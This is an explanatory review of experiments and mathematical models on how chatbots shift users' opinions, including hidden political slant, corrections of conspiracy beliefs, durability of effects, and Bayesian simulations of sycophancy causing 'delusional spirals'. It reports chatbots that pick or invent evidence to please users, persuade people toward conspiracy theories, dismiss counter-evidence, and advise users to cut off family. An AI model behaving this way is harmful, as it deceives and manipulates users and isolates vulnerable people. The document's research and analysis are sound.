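The summary written without a political instruction moved readers by a tenth of a point, a standardized effect of 0.14, which is below the 0.2 that researchers conventionally call small. The effect was not statistically significant among liberals, moderates or conservatives separately. Splitting a sample makes a small effect harder to detect, but a further analysis moderately supported there being no effect within the groups, which is hard to reconcile with the overall result. The comparison was also with Wikipedia, which may itself be slanted. There is firmer evidence that deliberate liberal framing moved readers of every political persuasion, by about 0.2 points, without using any false statements.

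A chatbot's hidden slant can also shift users' opinions during conversation. Fisher, Feng and colleagues, in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, let 299 Democrats and Republicans talk freely with a chatbot that the researchers had made liberal, conservative or neutral. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), participants had no warning that their chatbot might be biased. In one task they formed opinions on political topics, many of them obscure, such as covenant marriage. In the other they divided a city's budget between services. After a few exchanges, members of both parties shifted towards the chatbot's side, even when it opposed their own politics. People who said they knew more about AI shifted somewhat less.

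This experiment shows that people can follow a slant they haven't been warned about, but it can't show how strong an ordinary chatbot's slant is, because the researchers planted the bias. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) comes a little closer to measuring an ordinary chatbot's slant. About 600 people gave their opinions twice, and most of them spoke aloud with a chatbot in between. The control group's opinions barely changed. Every group that talked to a chatbot shifted relative to the control group, even though the researchers had not told the chatbots to persuade anyone.

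### Corrections of false beliefs

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on corrections. In the experiment, 2,190 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds of messages. Belief in the theory fell by about a fifth on average, for example from 80 to 64 out of 100. Most participants therefore still leaned towards the theory afterwards.

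People seem to have changed their beliefs because of the evidence the chatbot presented. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) describes a follow-up in which the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people without presenting counterevidence, and the effect disappeared.

People might have listened to the chatbot because they think of machines as neutral. A preregistered experiment by Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) tested this with 955 people who each held a conspiracy belief or another poorly supported belief. The researchers told some that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to a human expert. Belief fell in both groups, with no significant difference between them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues likewise cite earlier work in which labelling political messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.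 For the man with the mould, this would mean that good reasons to doubt his theory might help whether they came from a chatbot or a specialist, though a specialist would rarely have time to answer each of his points late in the evening.

The same ability can also spread false beliefs. A later study by Costello and colleagues, which Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite, found that language models can effectively persuade people to believe conspiracy theories. A persuasive chatbot can therefore leave its users better or worse informed, depending on which position it argues for, and users who cannot tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones have little protection if it argues for a false one.

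### How long the changes last

All these experiments measured opinions within minutes of the conversation. Several research teams went back to the participants later.

| Experiment | Subject | Time since conversation | Share of the change that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues, 2024 | Conspiracy beliefs | 2 months | Nearly all |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | British political issues | 1 month | 36–42% |
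| Lin and colleagues | American presidential candidates | More than 1 month | About a third |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | British political issues | 5–10 months | 14% |

The figure for American voters is the least well supported of the four. Lin and colleagues measured how much each person moved during the conversation and found that 34 per cent of that movement remained at the follow-up. When they instead compared people who had talked to one chatbot with people who had talked to the other, 26 per cent of the original difference remained, and chance could explain it. They prefer the first method because in their simulations it detected a real lasting effect 85 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for the direct comparison. But the first method loses the main benefit of random assignment, because it follows everyone who changed, for whatever reason. If the 16 per cent of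 participants who did not return had all gone back to their old views, the share of movement remaining would drop from 34 per cent to about a quarter.

In September 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of their participants again. The chatbots' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. In a separate experiment, a chatbot raised much more money for a children's charity than professional fundraisers did, but four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

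Most of the fading in these results seems to happen early. If people lost 60 per cent of the remaining change every month, about 1 per cent would be left after five months and almost nothing after ten. In fact 14 per cent remained, so part of the change seems to last much longer than the rest, though the two experiments used different models and issues.

It isn't clear why corrections of conspiracy beliefs last so much better. One possible reason is that the participants in that experiment had supplied both the theory and their reasons for it, so the chatbot's evidence addressed something they had thought about. Another is that people hear the other side of a political question every week but seldom hear a detailed defence of their particular conspiracy theory. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) also reports a lasting effect, in which a chatbot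 persuaded people to judge certain behaviour more leniently. The shift was still there after two weeks, while the control group's ratings stayed almost constant. However, the lenient condition had only 47 people, and two weeks is a much shorter follow-up than two months.

### Whether repeated conversations add up

The effect of one conversation mostly fades, but people who use a chatbot every day may have the next conversation before it does. Suppose that each monthly conversation moves someone ten points towards the chatbot's opinion, and 40 per cent of any change remains by the next one. After each of the first four conversations, the total shift will be 10, 14, 15.6 and 16.2 points, and it will never pass 17. Daily conversations leave less time for fading and could add up to a far larger shift, unless the chatbot soon runs out of new arguments. Experiments are needed to find out which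 happens.

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) provided early evidence that a bias can accumulate. The study tested 1,401 people across several experiments. In the main one, participants briefly saw an array of twelve faces and judged whether the faces looked more sad or more happy on average. They answered "sad" slightly more often than "happy", about 53 per cent of the time. The researchers then trained an algorithm on these judgements, and it exaggerated the tendency, answering "sad" about 65 per cent of the time.

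A new group of people then did the same task with the algorithm. On each trial they gave their own answer, saw the algorithm's, and could then change theirs. Before working with the algorithm, they called about half of the arrays sad. While working with it, they called about 56 per cent sad in their first answers, and the bias grew over the trials. This shows more than deference, because they gave those answers before seeing the algorithm's answer for that array. The bias did not grow this way when people saw another person's answers instead. Glickman and Sharot attribute the difference partly to the algorithm exaggerating the original bias and partly to how people regard AI. Participants often did not realize how much the algorithm had influenced them.

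The algorithm was not a chatbot and gave no reasons. Judgements about twelve faces seen for half a second are also much easier to shift than opinions about immigration, which people's memories, friends and principles reinforce. The algorithm did not adapt to the people it worked with, so the experiments followed the loop from people to AI and back only once. In a related task with moving dots, an accurate algorithm made people more accurate, so repetition moved people towards the algorithm's judgements whether those were right or wrong.

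Studies with several conversations over days or weeks are still rare. In *Talk2AI*, Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026) had 770 Italians each talk to the same model once a week for four weeks about the same topic, which was climate change, anxiety about mathematics, or health misinformation. After each conversation, participants rated how convinced they were of their initial arguments and how much the conversation had changed their opinion. The data seem ideal for testing whether opinion changes accumulate over repeated conversations, but the paper describes the dataset without reporting whether they did.

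Anyone can now analyse those data, but the results may be hard to interpret. Participants rated how much their opinion had changed but not in which direction, so someone who reported a change of 30 every week may have moved steadily towards the chatbot's opinion or back and forth. Only 814 of the 2,644 people who registered completed all four conversations, and those who stayed may have been the ones who enjoyed arguing with a chatbot. The researchers had also told the models to point out fallacies in the user's arguments, which ordinary chatbots seldom do unasked.

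Over a month, Rani and colleagues had 67 people judge whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake, discuss them with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, and then judge new ones alone. With the chatbot's help, their accuracy rose by 21 per cent on average. But by the fourth week, their accuracy on new headlines without help had fallen by 15.3 per cent compared with the start. Over the same period, the rate at which they agreed with the chatbot in conversation rose from 20.9 to 28.5 per cent.

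Participants' growing agreement with the chatbot may reflect growing dependence, but the researchers had removed every item that the chatbot got wrong before the study began. Participants who agreed with it more as the weeks passed were therefore learning, correctly, that it was a reliable source for these headlines. The decline in their unaided judgement is more worrying, though each person's score in a session came from only four new items. People's reliance on the chatbot seems to have grown in this study, which is different from their opinion on one question shifting further over time. Repetition also changed people's attitudes to the chatbot in the five-day experiment by Akbulut and colleagues.

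So far, repetition has measurably affected people's quick judgements and how they regard and use a chatbot. It is still unknown whether a month of conversations about one political or personal question moves someone further than a single conversation does. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues list this among the questions for future work. Their participants often took part more than once, but mostly on different issues.

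### Paid experiments and ordinary use

The effects are probably smaller outside these experiments. The researchers paid people to talk about politics, and few people would otherwise choose to spend nine minutes getting facts about public sector pay from a chatbot. Nobody argued for the other side, as relatives, newspapers and rival parties do in real life. The researchers also often assigned the topic, so participants may have had only a weak opinion on it to begin with.

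The chatbots also disagreed with people far more than ordinary chatbots do. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 16 of 27 people changed their opinion when their chatbot always opposed them, compared with 9 of 29 with a balanced chatbot and 9 of 27 with one that reinforced their view. The groups were small, and the difference between the opposing and reinforcing chatbots was not significant. Still, a chatbot that has already moved halfway to the user's position has less room to change the user's opinion.

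Some participants may have reported a change because they guessed that the researchers wanted one. This can't be the whole explanation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that people who only wanted to please would be unlikely to still give different answers five to ten months later.

Other features of the experiments could make the measured effects smaller than those in everyday use. Participants in the voter experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to a press summary by Nature Asia (2025), and may have been on their guard. Someone who asks a chatbot which school to choose or whether to trust a diagnosis has no such warning and usually wants an answer. People also tend to ask about things they haven't made up their minds about, and the results for the ballot measure on psychedelics suggest that such opinions may change easily. Users may also have relied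 on the same chatbot for months and found it right about things like recipes and tax forms, whereas participants in an experiment have no such history with it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note that messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective, although nobody has shown that this applies to a familiar chatbot.

Choosing the topic can make a person harder or easier to persuade. People who choose their own subject may care and know more about it, which would make them harder to persuade. But the conspiracy believers in the experiment by Costello and colleagues also chose their own subject, and the changes in their beliefs lasted longer than the changes in opinion among people who were assigned one. The man with the mould also chose his subject, because he already suspects the answer. A chatbot could relieve his worry with one good explanation, or it could give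 him the reasons he was hoping to find.

To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to assign the topic to some people and let others choose. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports a 28-day trial that did this. Participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Some were assigned a personal topic, some were assigned an impersonal one, and others chose what to discuss. Emotional support from the chatbot was better only when people had chosen it, but their preferences shifted even when they had not. If the same holds for opinions, researchers who assign topics could misjudge how much people value a conversation but still detect that it changed their opinions.

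## Mathematical models of two parties who update on each other

Mathematical models can show where a user and a chatbot would end up if the effects of repeated conversations added up, but not whether those effects add up in real people. In the oldest models, each side's views move part of the way towards the other's. In newer ones, the user treats each reply as evidence, and a chatbot that tends to agree with them can make them almost certain of something false.

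### Averaging

In the simplest model, which Morris DeGroot published in 1974, a person's next opinion is a weighted average of their current opinion and the opinions they hear. Suppose the man with the mould rates the danger at 8 and a chatbot rates it at 4. In each round, he moves 10 per cent of the way towards the chatbot's position, and the chatbot moves 40 per cent of the way towards his.

| Round | User | Chatbot | Gap |
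|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 7.6 | 5.6 | 2 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 6.4 | 1 |
| 3 | 7.3 | 6.8 | 0.5 |
| Eventually | 7.2 | 7.2 | 0 |

The gap halves each time because the two moves together cover half of it. The chatbot always moves four times as far as the man, so it covers four-fifths of the original distance, and they meet at 7.2. If they had moved 5 and 20 per cent, they would have met at the same point, but later. The meeting point depends on how much each side moves relative to the other, regardless of which of them was right.

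Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen added stubbornness to the model in 1990. In their version, each party also gives some weight to its original opinion when it updates. If the man and the chatbot both give their starting positions a weight of 20 per cent, they settle at about 7.5 and 6.1, and the remaining gap of 1.3 points never closes.

In other models, called "bounded confidence" models, two people influence each other only if their opinions differ by less than a set amount. *Opinion Dynamics with Highly Oscillating Opinions* (Vargas-Pérez, Giráldez-Cru and Cordón, 2025) describes one. If the man ignores any opinion three or more points from his own, he will ignore a chatbot at 4. But if the chatbot has no such limit and moves to 5.6 in the first round, he starts to listen, and they eventually meet at about 7.5, which is closer to his starting position than to the chatbot's.

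Researchers have compared these mathematical models with conversations between language models, with mixed results. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) reports that most of the language models tested followed the averaging rules closely, with Mistral Large the main exception. In *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026) had groups of 30 copies of a language model exchange posts about climate change, vaccines and gun control. Averaging predicted the results much better with an added constant pull towards one opinion, which depended on the language model and the topic. The pull reduced the error in the predicted average opinion by up to 88 per cent. Allowing for stubbornness hardly helped, because the copies gave their assigned starting opinions a weight of at most 4 per cent.

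This supports the suspicion that some of GPT-4o's movement in Jiang and colleagues' debates was a return to its default answer. But Probine and colleagues warn that the constant pull may partly reflect how they worded their instructions or measured opinions.

A chatbot also lacks the lasting opinion that DeGroot's model gives each participant. *BOUNDARY_SYNC* (2026) suggests that language models influence one another only through the current prompt. The chatbot's earlier concessions therefore affect its replies only within the same chat. In a new chat without memory, it starts again from 4, while the man starts from the opinion he held at the end of the last one.

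### Why averaging cannot make both sides more extreme

A weighted average of 4 and 8 can't be less than 4 or more than 8, so both positions stay in that range however many rounds of averaging follow. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, call this the convex-hull bound. Stubbornness doesn't change it, because it pulls each side back to a starting position inside the range, and a limit on how distant a view each side will consider only rules out some moves. Averaging can therefore explain mirroring, persuasion and meeting in between, but not a conversation in which the man goes from 8 to 10 while the chatbot goes from 6 to 8.

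Adding repulsion to a model can produce extreme opinions. In another model that Vargas-Pérez and colleagues test, people whose opinions are far enough apart push each other further away, sometimes to the ends of the scale. This describes a quarrel quite well, but it can't explain how a user and a chatbot become more extreme while agreeing with each other, because repulsion pushes two people in opposite directions.

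Pokharel and Dantu had three copies of a language model discuss which disease would explain a set of symptoms. In many runs with Llama-3.1-70B, the probability given to the correct disease rose above the highest value that any copy had given at the start. The researchers attribute this to a hidden anchor, an opinion from the model's training that keeps influencing its answers. For Llama, a mathematical model with such an anchor predicted new runs far better than one that only averaged the copies' opinions, but for gpt-oss-20b it did worse.

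An anchor pulls both parties towards the chatbot's default answer, as a silent third participant with that opinion might. It could draw a user at 8 and a chatbot at 6 towards 10 only if the default were above 8. If the default is 6, the anchor pulls both back towards 6.

Two people's opinions can also move past both starting points without an anchor, if each person treats the other's opinion as new evidence. Suppose two doctors are undecided about whether a patient has asthma. They run different tests, and each concludes that the probability is 70 per cent. Two independent findings are stronger evidence than one, so after comparing notes both should be about 84 per cent sure, whereas averaging their opinions would leave them at 70. If the second doctor had only repeated the first one's opinion, both should have stayed at 70. Two recent models of sycophancy cover the case where a user mistakes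 a chatbot's repetition of the user's own opinion for independent evidence.

### A chatbot that chooses evidence to please

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulate a user deciding between two possibilities. Their example is whether vaccines are safe, but the model applies equally well to whether mould is making the man ill. Suppose that it is not, and that he starts out undecided. Each round of the conversation has four steps.

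1. The man states one of the two views, choosing at random in proportion to his belief. If he is 70 per cent sure that the mould is making him ill, he says so 70 per cent of the time and says the opposite 30 per cent of the time.
2. The chatbot draws two pieces of evidence. Each one has a 3/5 chance of pointing to the truth and a 2/5 chance of pointing to the false belief.
3. The chatbot reports one piece. An impartial reply reports one of the two at random, truthfully. A sycophantic reply gives whatever best supports the view the man has just stated, even if the chatbot has to make it up.
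4. The man updates his belief using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. He assumes that the chatbot is impartial.

The sycophancy rate is the probability that a reply is sycophantic. At 0 per cent the chatbot is always impartial, and at 100 per cent it always supports what the user has just said.

The update is simple in terms of odds, the probability that the mould is making him ill divided by the probability that it isn't. Evidence of illness has probability 3/5 if he is right and 2/5 if he is wrong, so each report of it multiplies the odds by 1.5, and each report to the contrary divides them by 1.5. If he starts at even odds, three more reports for his suspicion than against it make him 77 per cent sure, and six more make him 92 per cent sure. Twelve more multiply the odds by about 130, which makes him over 99 per cent sure.

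As the man in this model becomes surer of his view, he states it more often, and the chatbot supports it more often. His belief and the chatbot's replies both become more one-sided and can end up far from where they started, even though the chatbot has no opinion of its own and isn't trying to convince him of anything.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of eleven sycophancy rates. They counted a conversation as a "catastrophic delusional spiral" if the user became at least 99 per cent sure of the false belief. With an impartial chatbot, a spiral requires a long run of misleading evidence, and the likelihoods imply that it happens in less than 1 per cent of conversations. With a chatbot that was always sycophantic, it happened in half of them. Because that chatbot's replies contained no information about the world, users were as likely to become certain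 of the false belief as of the true one. Even a sycophancy rate of 10 per cent produced significantly more spirals than an impartial chatbot.

In *The Sycophancy Externality*, Konigsberg (2026) repeated the simulation with 50 rounds and found that 44.5 per cent of users ended up deluded at a sycophancy rate of 80 per cent.

A chatbot that makes up evidence could mislead people even if its claims didn't depend on their opinions. To separate this effect from that of sycophancy, Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that made random claims. It caused some spirals, but fewer than the sycophantic chatbot at every rate.

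### Truthful chatbots and warned users

A chatbot that reports only true evidence can still mislead people by choosing which evidence to report. Suppose a user states a false belief and the chatbot has two true pieces of evidence to choose from, each with a 3/5 chance of supporting the truth. Both support the truth 36 per cent of the time (3/5 × 3/5). In the other 64 per cent of cases, at least one supports the false belief, and a sycophantic chatbot will report that one. A chatbot that picked at random would report evidence for the false belief only 40 per cent of the time.

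In the simulations, truthful chatbots caused fewer spirals than chatbots that could invent evidence. But they still caused more spirals as the sycophancy rate rose, and even at a rate of 10 per cent they caused significantly more than impartial chatbots did.

With the same likelihoods, a truthful chatbot that is always sycophantic creates a tipping point at about 71 per cent confidence in the false belief. A user below that point tends to drift back to the truth, because he still states the true view often enough to hear the evidence for it, while a user above it tends to drift further into the false belief. If the conversation can go on indefinitely, about 15 per cent of users who start undecided become 99 per cent sure of the false belief. The share rises to about 57 per cent among users who start 77 per cent sure, compared with less than 3 per cent of such users if the chatbot is impartial.

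Real users may be at greater risk in one respect, because a man who suspects mould will usually argue for that suspicion rather than say the opposite three times out of ten. If users always state the view they find more likely, the tipping point falls to 50 per cent, and about 26 per cent of those who start undecided end up deluded.

Chandra and colleagues also simulated users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic but didn't know how often. They estimated both the sycophancy rate and the truth from the replies. This made spirals much rarer than among unwarned users. PPC Land, a trade publication, points out that the scale on the graph for warned users goes up to only 1.5 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for the others. Spirals were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot at sycophancy rates from 10 to 50 per cent. Above 50 per cent they became rarer, because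 such frequent agreement is easy to spot.

Warned users have low rates of delusion largely because the model defines them as knowing every strategy the chatbot might use and weighing each reply correctly. Someone who reasons this well should be wrong only about one time in a hundred when 99 per cent sure. Unwarned users also calculate perfectly, but they start from a false assumption about the chatbot, and that assumption causes most of the delusions in the simulations.

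Combining the two remedies did not remove the risk either. When warned users talked to a truthful chatbot with a sycophancy rate of 20 per cent or more, spirals were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. The truthful chatbot misled warned users more often than the one that could invent evidence. Chandra and colleagues suspect that a biased selection of true facts is harder to detect than invented evidence.

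Warning users may protect them without helping their friends much. Konigsberg added a friend who talks to the user for ten rounds after the user finishes with the chatbot. Compared with an impartial chatbot, one with a sycophancy rate of 80 per cent lowered the friend's average belief in the truth by 9.8 percentage points if the user had not been warned, and by 9.4 points if the user had. Konigsberg argues that warned users pass on a moderate bias that their friends can't detect.

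A simpler explanation for much of this is that the friend misses out on most of the knowledge an impartial chatbot would have supplied. Warned users learn to distrust a very sycophantic chatbot and stay close to 50 per cent sure, so they have little information to pass on. Unwarned users become sure of the truth about as often as they become sure of the falsehood, so on average they pass on equally little. Konigsberg's measure counts this loss as contagion even when nobody has passed on a false belief.

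### Examples drawn from the user's own guess

Batista and Griffiths (2026) study a milder form of sycophancy in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. Their chatbot gives an example of what the user would typically see if the user's guess were correct, rather than the strongest support it can find. The user mistakes this for an example from the real world.

Suppose the man is 60 per cent sure that the mould is making him ill, and that the evidence has the same likelihoods as before. He states this view 60 per cent of the time and the opposite view 40 per cent of the time, and the chatbot gives an example to match. Overall, the example points to illness 52 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), which raises his confidence to 69 per cent. The rest of the time it points the other way and lowers his confidence to 50 per cent. His average confidence, weighted by how often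 each outcome happens, is still exactly 60 per cent.

Batista and Griffiths prove that this holds for any number of hypotheses. The examples come up exactly as often as the user already expects, so on average the user learns nothing from them. Individual users still become more certain, because each example changes what they are likely to say next. Of 100 men who start out 60 per cent sure that the mould was making them ill, about 60 would eventually become certain that it was and about 40 that it wasn't, whatever the truth. If the examples came from the real world instead, nearly all would eventually reach the right answer.

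The researchers tested this idea on 557 people with a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and tried to guess the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers had to be even, but many people guess something narrower, such as "increases by two". Over three rounds, participants stated a guess, rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, and got a new sequence from a chatbot based on GPT-5.1. The researchers gave the chatbot different instructions in each of five groups.

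| Chatbot | How it chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | From a fixed list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Disconfirming | To fit the rule but contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Agreeable | No instruction, but told to praise the user's thinking | 11.8% | – |
| Confirming | To fit both the rule and the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default | No instruction | 5.9% | +5.4 |

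Seeing 8, 10, 12 doesn't help someone who guessed "increases by two" distinguish that guess from the true rule, whereas a sequence such as 14, 2, 30 would rule the guess out. The confirming chatbot could therefore mislead people even though all its examples were valid. The default chatbot had much the same effect, although it had no instructions to confirm guesses. Praise alone doesn't seem to explain the result, since people with the agreeable chatbot found the rule at least as often as those with the default one.

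The evidence on confidence is stronger than the evidence on finding the rule. Among people who never found the rule, confidence rose by 10.5 points with the confirming chatbot and fell by 15.8 with the disconfirming one. But 8.4 per cent of people with the confirming chatbot found the rule, against 14.1 per cent with the disconfirming one, and that difference could easily be chance. The difference between the random and default chatbots is much too large for chance to explain easily, although that comparison was not planned in advance.

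More people dropped out of the random group than any other, perhaps because they were stuck. About 16 per cent of that group never gave a final confidence rating. If a similar share had stayed and failed to find the rule, the success rate would have been about 25 per cent, still over four times the default group's rate.

The puzzle is also easier to control than a real question. The researchers could give the random chatbot a list of examples that fit the true rule, but no such list exists for a man who wants to know why he is tired. Participants in Wason's original experiment could propose their own sequences, but here they had to rely on the chatbot's. A 5-point increase in confidence about a number puzzle is also much less serious than a delusion. Batista and Griffiths cite earlier experiments by Rathje and colleagues in which agreeable chatbots also made people's attitudes more extreme.

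### Where real users depart from the models

The Decoder, a news site, objects that Chandra and colleagues reduce complex beliefs to a choice between two answers and real people to ideal reasoners. The model does make both simplifications, but they could make the danger look either larger or smaller than it is, so each of the model's main assumptions has to be checked separately.

The unwarned user treats every reply as independent evidence. Many real users notice at least some of the sycophancy, as participants did in the debates run by Jiang and colleagues. Users who therefore discount the chatbot's agreement will be harder to mislead than the model predicts. But noticing sycophancy does not always make people sceptical. Chandra and colleagues cite studies in which some users stopped taking an agreeable chatbot seriously, while others decided that its agreement was justified or even welcome.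 Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, whose delusions made the news in 2025, both came to suspect their chatbots of flattery but kept spiralling.

It can also be hard to tell that two pieces of evidence come from the same source. If the man tells his sister what the chatbot said, and she repeats it to him a week later, he may count it twice. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) simulates this problem with language models in place of people. In each of three rounds, a model received a report from an AI and up to three human retellings that added nothing new. Training the models to give less weight to second-hand reports reduced the errors by about 65 to 91 per cent, depending on the model and the measure. People don't get such training, and a chatbot with memory makes the problem worse when it repeats a user's old guess as fact.

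Real users also have other sources of information, which usually protect them. In the model of Chandra and colleagues, a user who is already convinced of the false belief and talks to a truthful but always sycophantic chatbot would need about seven impartial pieces of evidence from elsewhere for every five replies to stop drifting further. If the chatbot can make things up, the user would need five pieces for every reply. A doctor's appointment and a talk with a friend could easily outweigh a few messages, but probably not hundreds of messages a week, unless the doctor offers something much stronger than an ordinary piece of evidence, as a clear test result often is.

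In *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026), Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti examine how strong outside evidence has to be to overturn a user's belief. In their equations, the user's scepticism pulls the belief back to an undecided position, while the chatbot's agreement pushes it further in the direction it already leans. The strength of that push is the chatbot's tendency to echo the user multiplied by the user's love of flattery, so it disappears if either is zero. The user returns to being undecided if the push is below a certain threshold and settles on one side if it is above. At twice the threshold, the equations imply a confidence of about 90 per cent. Weak evidence against the belief lowers that confidence a little, but strong enough evidence makes the position unstable, and the user switches to the other side. The equations describe a possible mechanism, and the researchers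 did not fit them to data from real users.

Other sources of information protect people only while they keep using them and take them seriously. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that chatbots sometimes dismissed the counter-evidence users brought. One user quoted in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who distance themselves from friends trying to help, because ChatGPT tells them those friends are the problem. Torres cut ties with his family on a chatbot's advice. The model assumes users have no other sources, which makes it too pessimistic about most people, but this assumption can become accurate for the few who withdraw from everyone else.

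The outcome depends heavily on the sycophancy rate, which stays constant in the model. A truthful chatbot tends to bring even a convinced user back towards the truth if its rate is below about 42 per cent, and tends to push the user further away if its rate is higher. For a chatbot that invents evidence, the threshold is about 17 per cent. Chandra and colleagues roughly estimate the rate for real models at 50 to 70 per cent, based on the SycEval benchmark. But Batista and Griffiths report that, on the same benchmark, models switched from a correct to an incorrect answer in only 14.7 per cent of cases. Neither figure measures how often a chatbot supports a false belief in a long personal conversation, so it is unclear whether real chatbots are above or below these thresholds.

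The rate is also unlikely to stay the same throughout a conversation. One rater of chats for *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) wrote that GPT-4o became "more and more sycophantic", while another noted that GPT-5 calmed the user's more delusional impulses. These are individual remarks, not averages. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) finds that longer runs of validating replies are associated with worse safety scores later in the conversation, and argues that each unchallenged turn makes it harder for the model to step in. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) finds that users and chatbots influence each other in real chat logs. Assuming a constant rate therefore understates the danger when a chatbot becomes more agreeable over time and overstates it when the chatbot begins to push back.

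Finally, real questions seldom have only two possible answers. The man could be tired because of asthma, poor sleep, stress or something nobody has thought of. With more alternatives, any one false explanation starts out less likely, so the user needs more support to become sure of it. Going from 1 per cent to 99 per cent takes 23 net validating replies instead of 12. But many alternatives can also help a false belief persist, as the number puzzle shows. Evidence that fits a narrow guess often fits the broader truth too, so the user can collect a lot of it without finding out that the guess is wrong. When something does contradict the belief, the user and the chatbot can revise their explanation to fit, which the model doesn't allow.

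The model is also better at explaining how a suspicion grows stronger than where it comes from. Even a belief that starts at a probability of one in a million would need only 46 net validating replies to reach 99 per cent. But how often a user in the model states a view is proportional to how strongly they believe it, so they would almost never mention this one, and the chatbot would have nothing to agree with. Torres came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe, an idea that few people would consider likely at the start. To explain a case like his, the model would need another step, in which the chatbot suggests the idea or the user raises it without yet believing it.

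## Do ordinary users become more extreme or more moderate?

Mathematical models show how a conversation could make a user certain of something false, but not how often this happens to ordinary people. In single-session experiments, chatbots on their usual settings left political opinions roughly unchanged and made people's decisions slightly more moderate. Chatbots that researchers told to agree with the user made opinions a little more extreme. The few experiments that lasted weeks mostly measured something other than opinions.

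### Echo chambers on social media

People had the same worry about social media before chatbots became popular. An echo chamber is a setting where a person mainly encounters views like their own and becomes more certain of them. The idea combines a claim about what people see with a claim about how that affects them.

People tend to choose sources that agree with them, which researchers call selective exposure. Researchers disagree about how often this amounts to an echo chamber. Ludovic Terren and Rosa Borge-Bravo reviewed 55 studies in *Echo Chambers on Social Media* (2021). Those that used records of online activity tended to find echo chambers, while those that asked people about their habits tended not to. Both kinds of study could be right, because someone who follows only like-minded accounts on one platform may still watch the television news and argue with colleagues.

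The evidence that like-minded posts change people's attitudes is weaker. During the 2020 US election, researchers worked with Meta, the company that owns Facebook, to change what people saw there. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues describe one of these experiments in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023). For three months they cut the posts that more than 23,000 users saw from like-minded sources by about a third, and the users' political attitudes did not measurably change. Turning off the algorithm that ranks posts had no measurable effect on attitudes either, according to Bocconi University's *Does X’s Algorithm Push Politics to the Right?*

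*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment that randomly gave nearly 5,000 active American users of X, formerly Twitter, either a ranked feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. People who switched to the ranked feed became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. People who switched the ranking off showed no comparable change. According to a summary by the University of St.Gallen, users kept following accounts they had found through the ranked feed, and the party they identified with did not change.

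The Facebook result doesn't prove that ranking never influenced its users, because they had already spent years with the ranked feed. Similarly, taking a chatbot away from people who have used it for a year might not change their opinions, even if the chatbot had influenced them.

People on social media read posts that others wrote for an audience, and they can see how many people liked them. A chatbot writes each reply for one user, after that user has said what they think. The user doesn't see a crowd of supporters, which may make the chatbot's agreement less impressive, but also doesn't encounter strangers who object.

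Users also steer a chatbot through the questions they ask. *Generative Echo Chamber?* (Nikhil Sharma, Vera Liao and Ziang Xiao, 2024), an early experiment, compared ordinary web search with a search system that answered in conversation. People asked the conversational system more one-sided questions, and the bias grew when the researchers gave the system an opinion that matched the user's. This shows selective exposure, but it doesn't show that anyone's opinion became more extreme.

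### Political opinions

The most direct evidence on political extremity comes from *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025). In three experiments, a total of 3,285 people rated their opinion on a political issue and their certainty about it before and after a short conversation.

*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which people discussed gun control with GPT-4o. One group used a version with no special instructions, another used one that validated their view, and a third used one that questioned it. A control group chatted with GPT-4o about owning dogs and cats. A second experiment used GPT-5 and added abortion, immigration and universal healthcare as topics.

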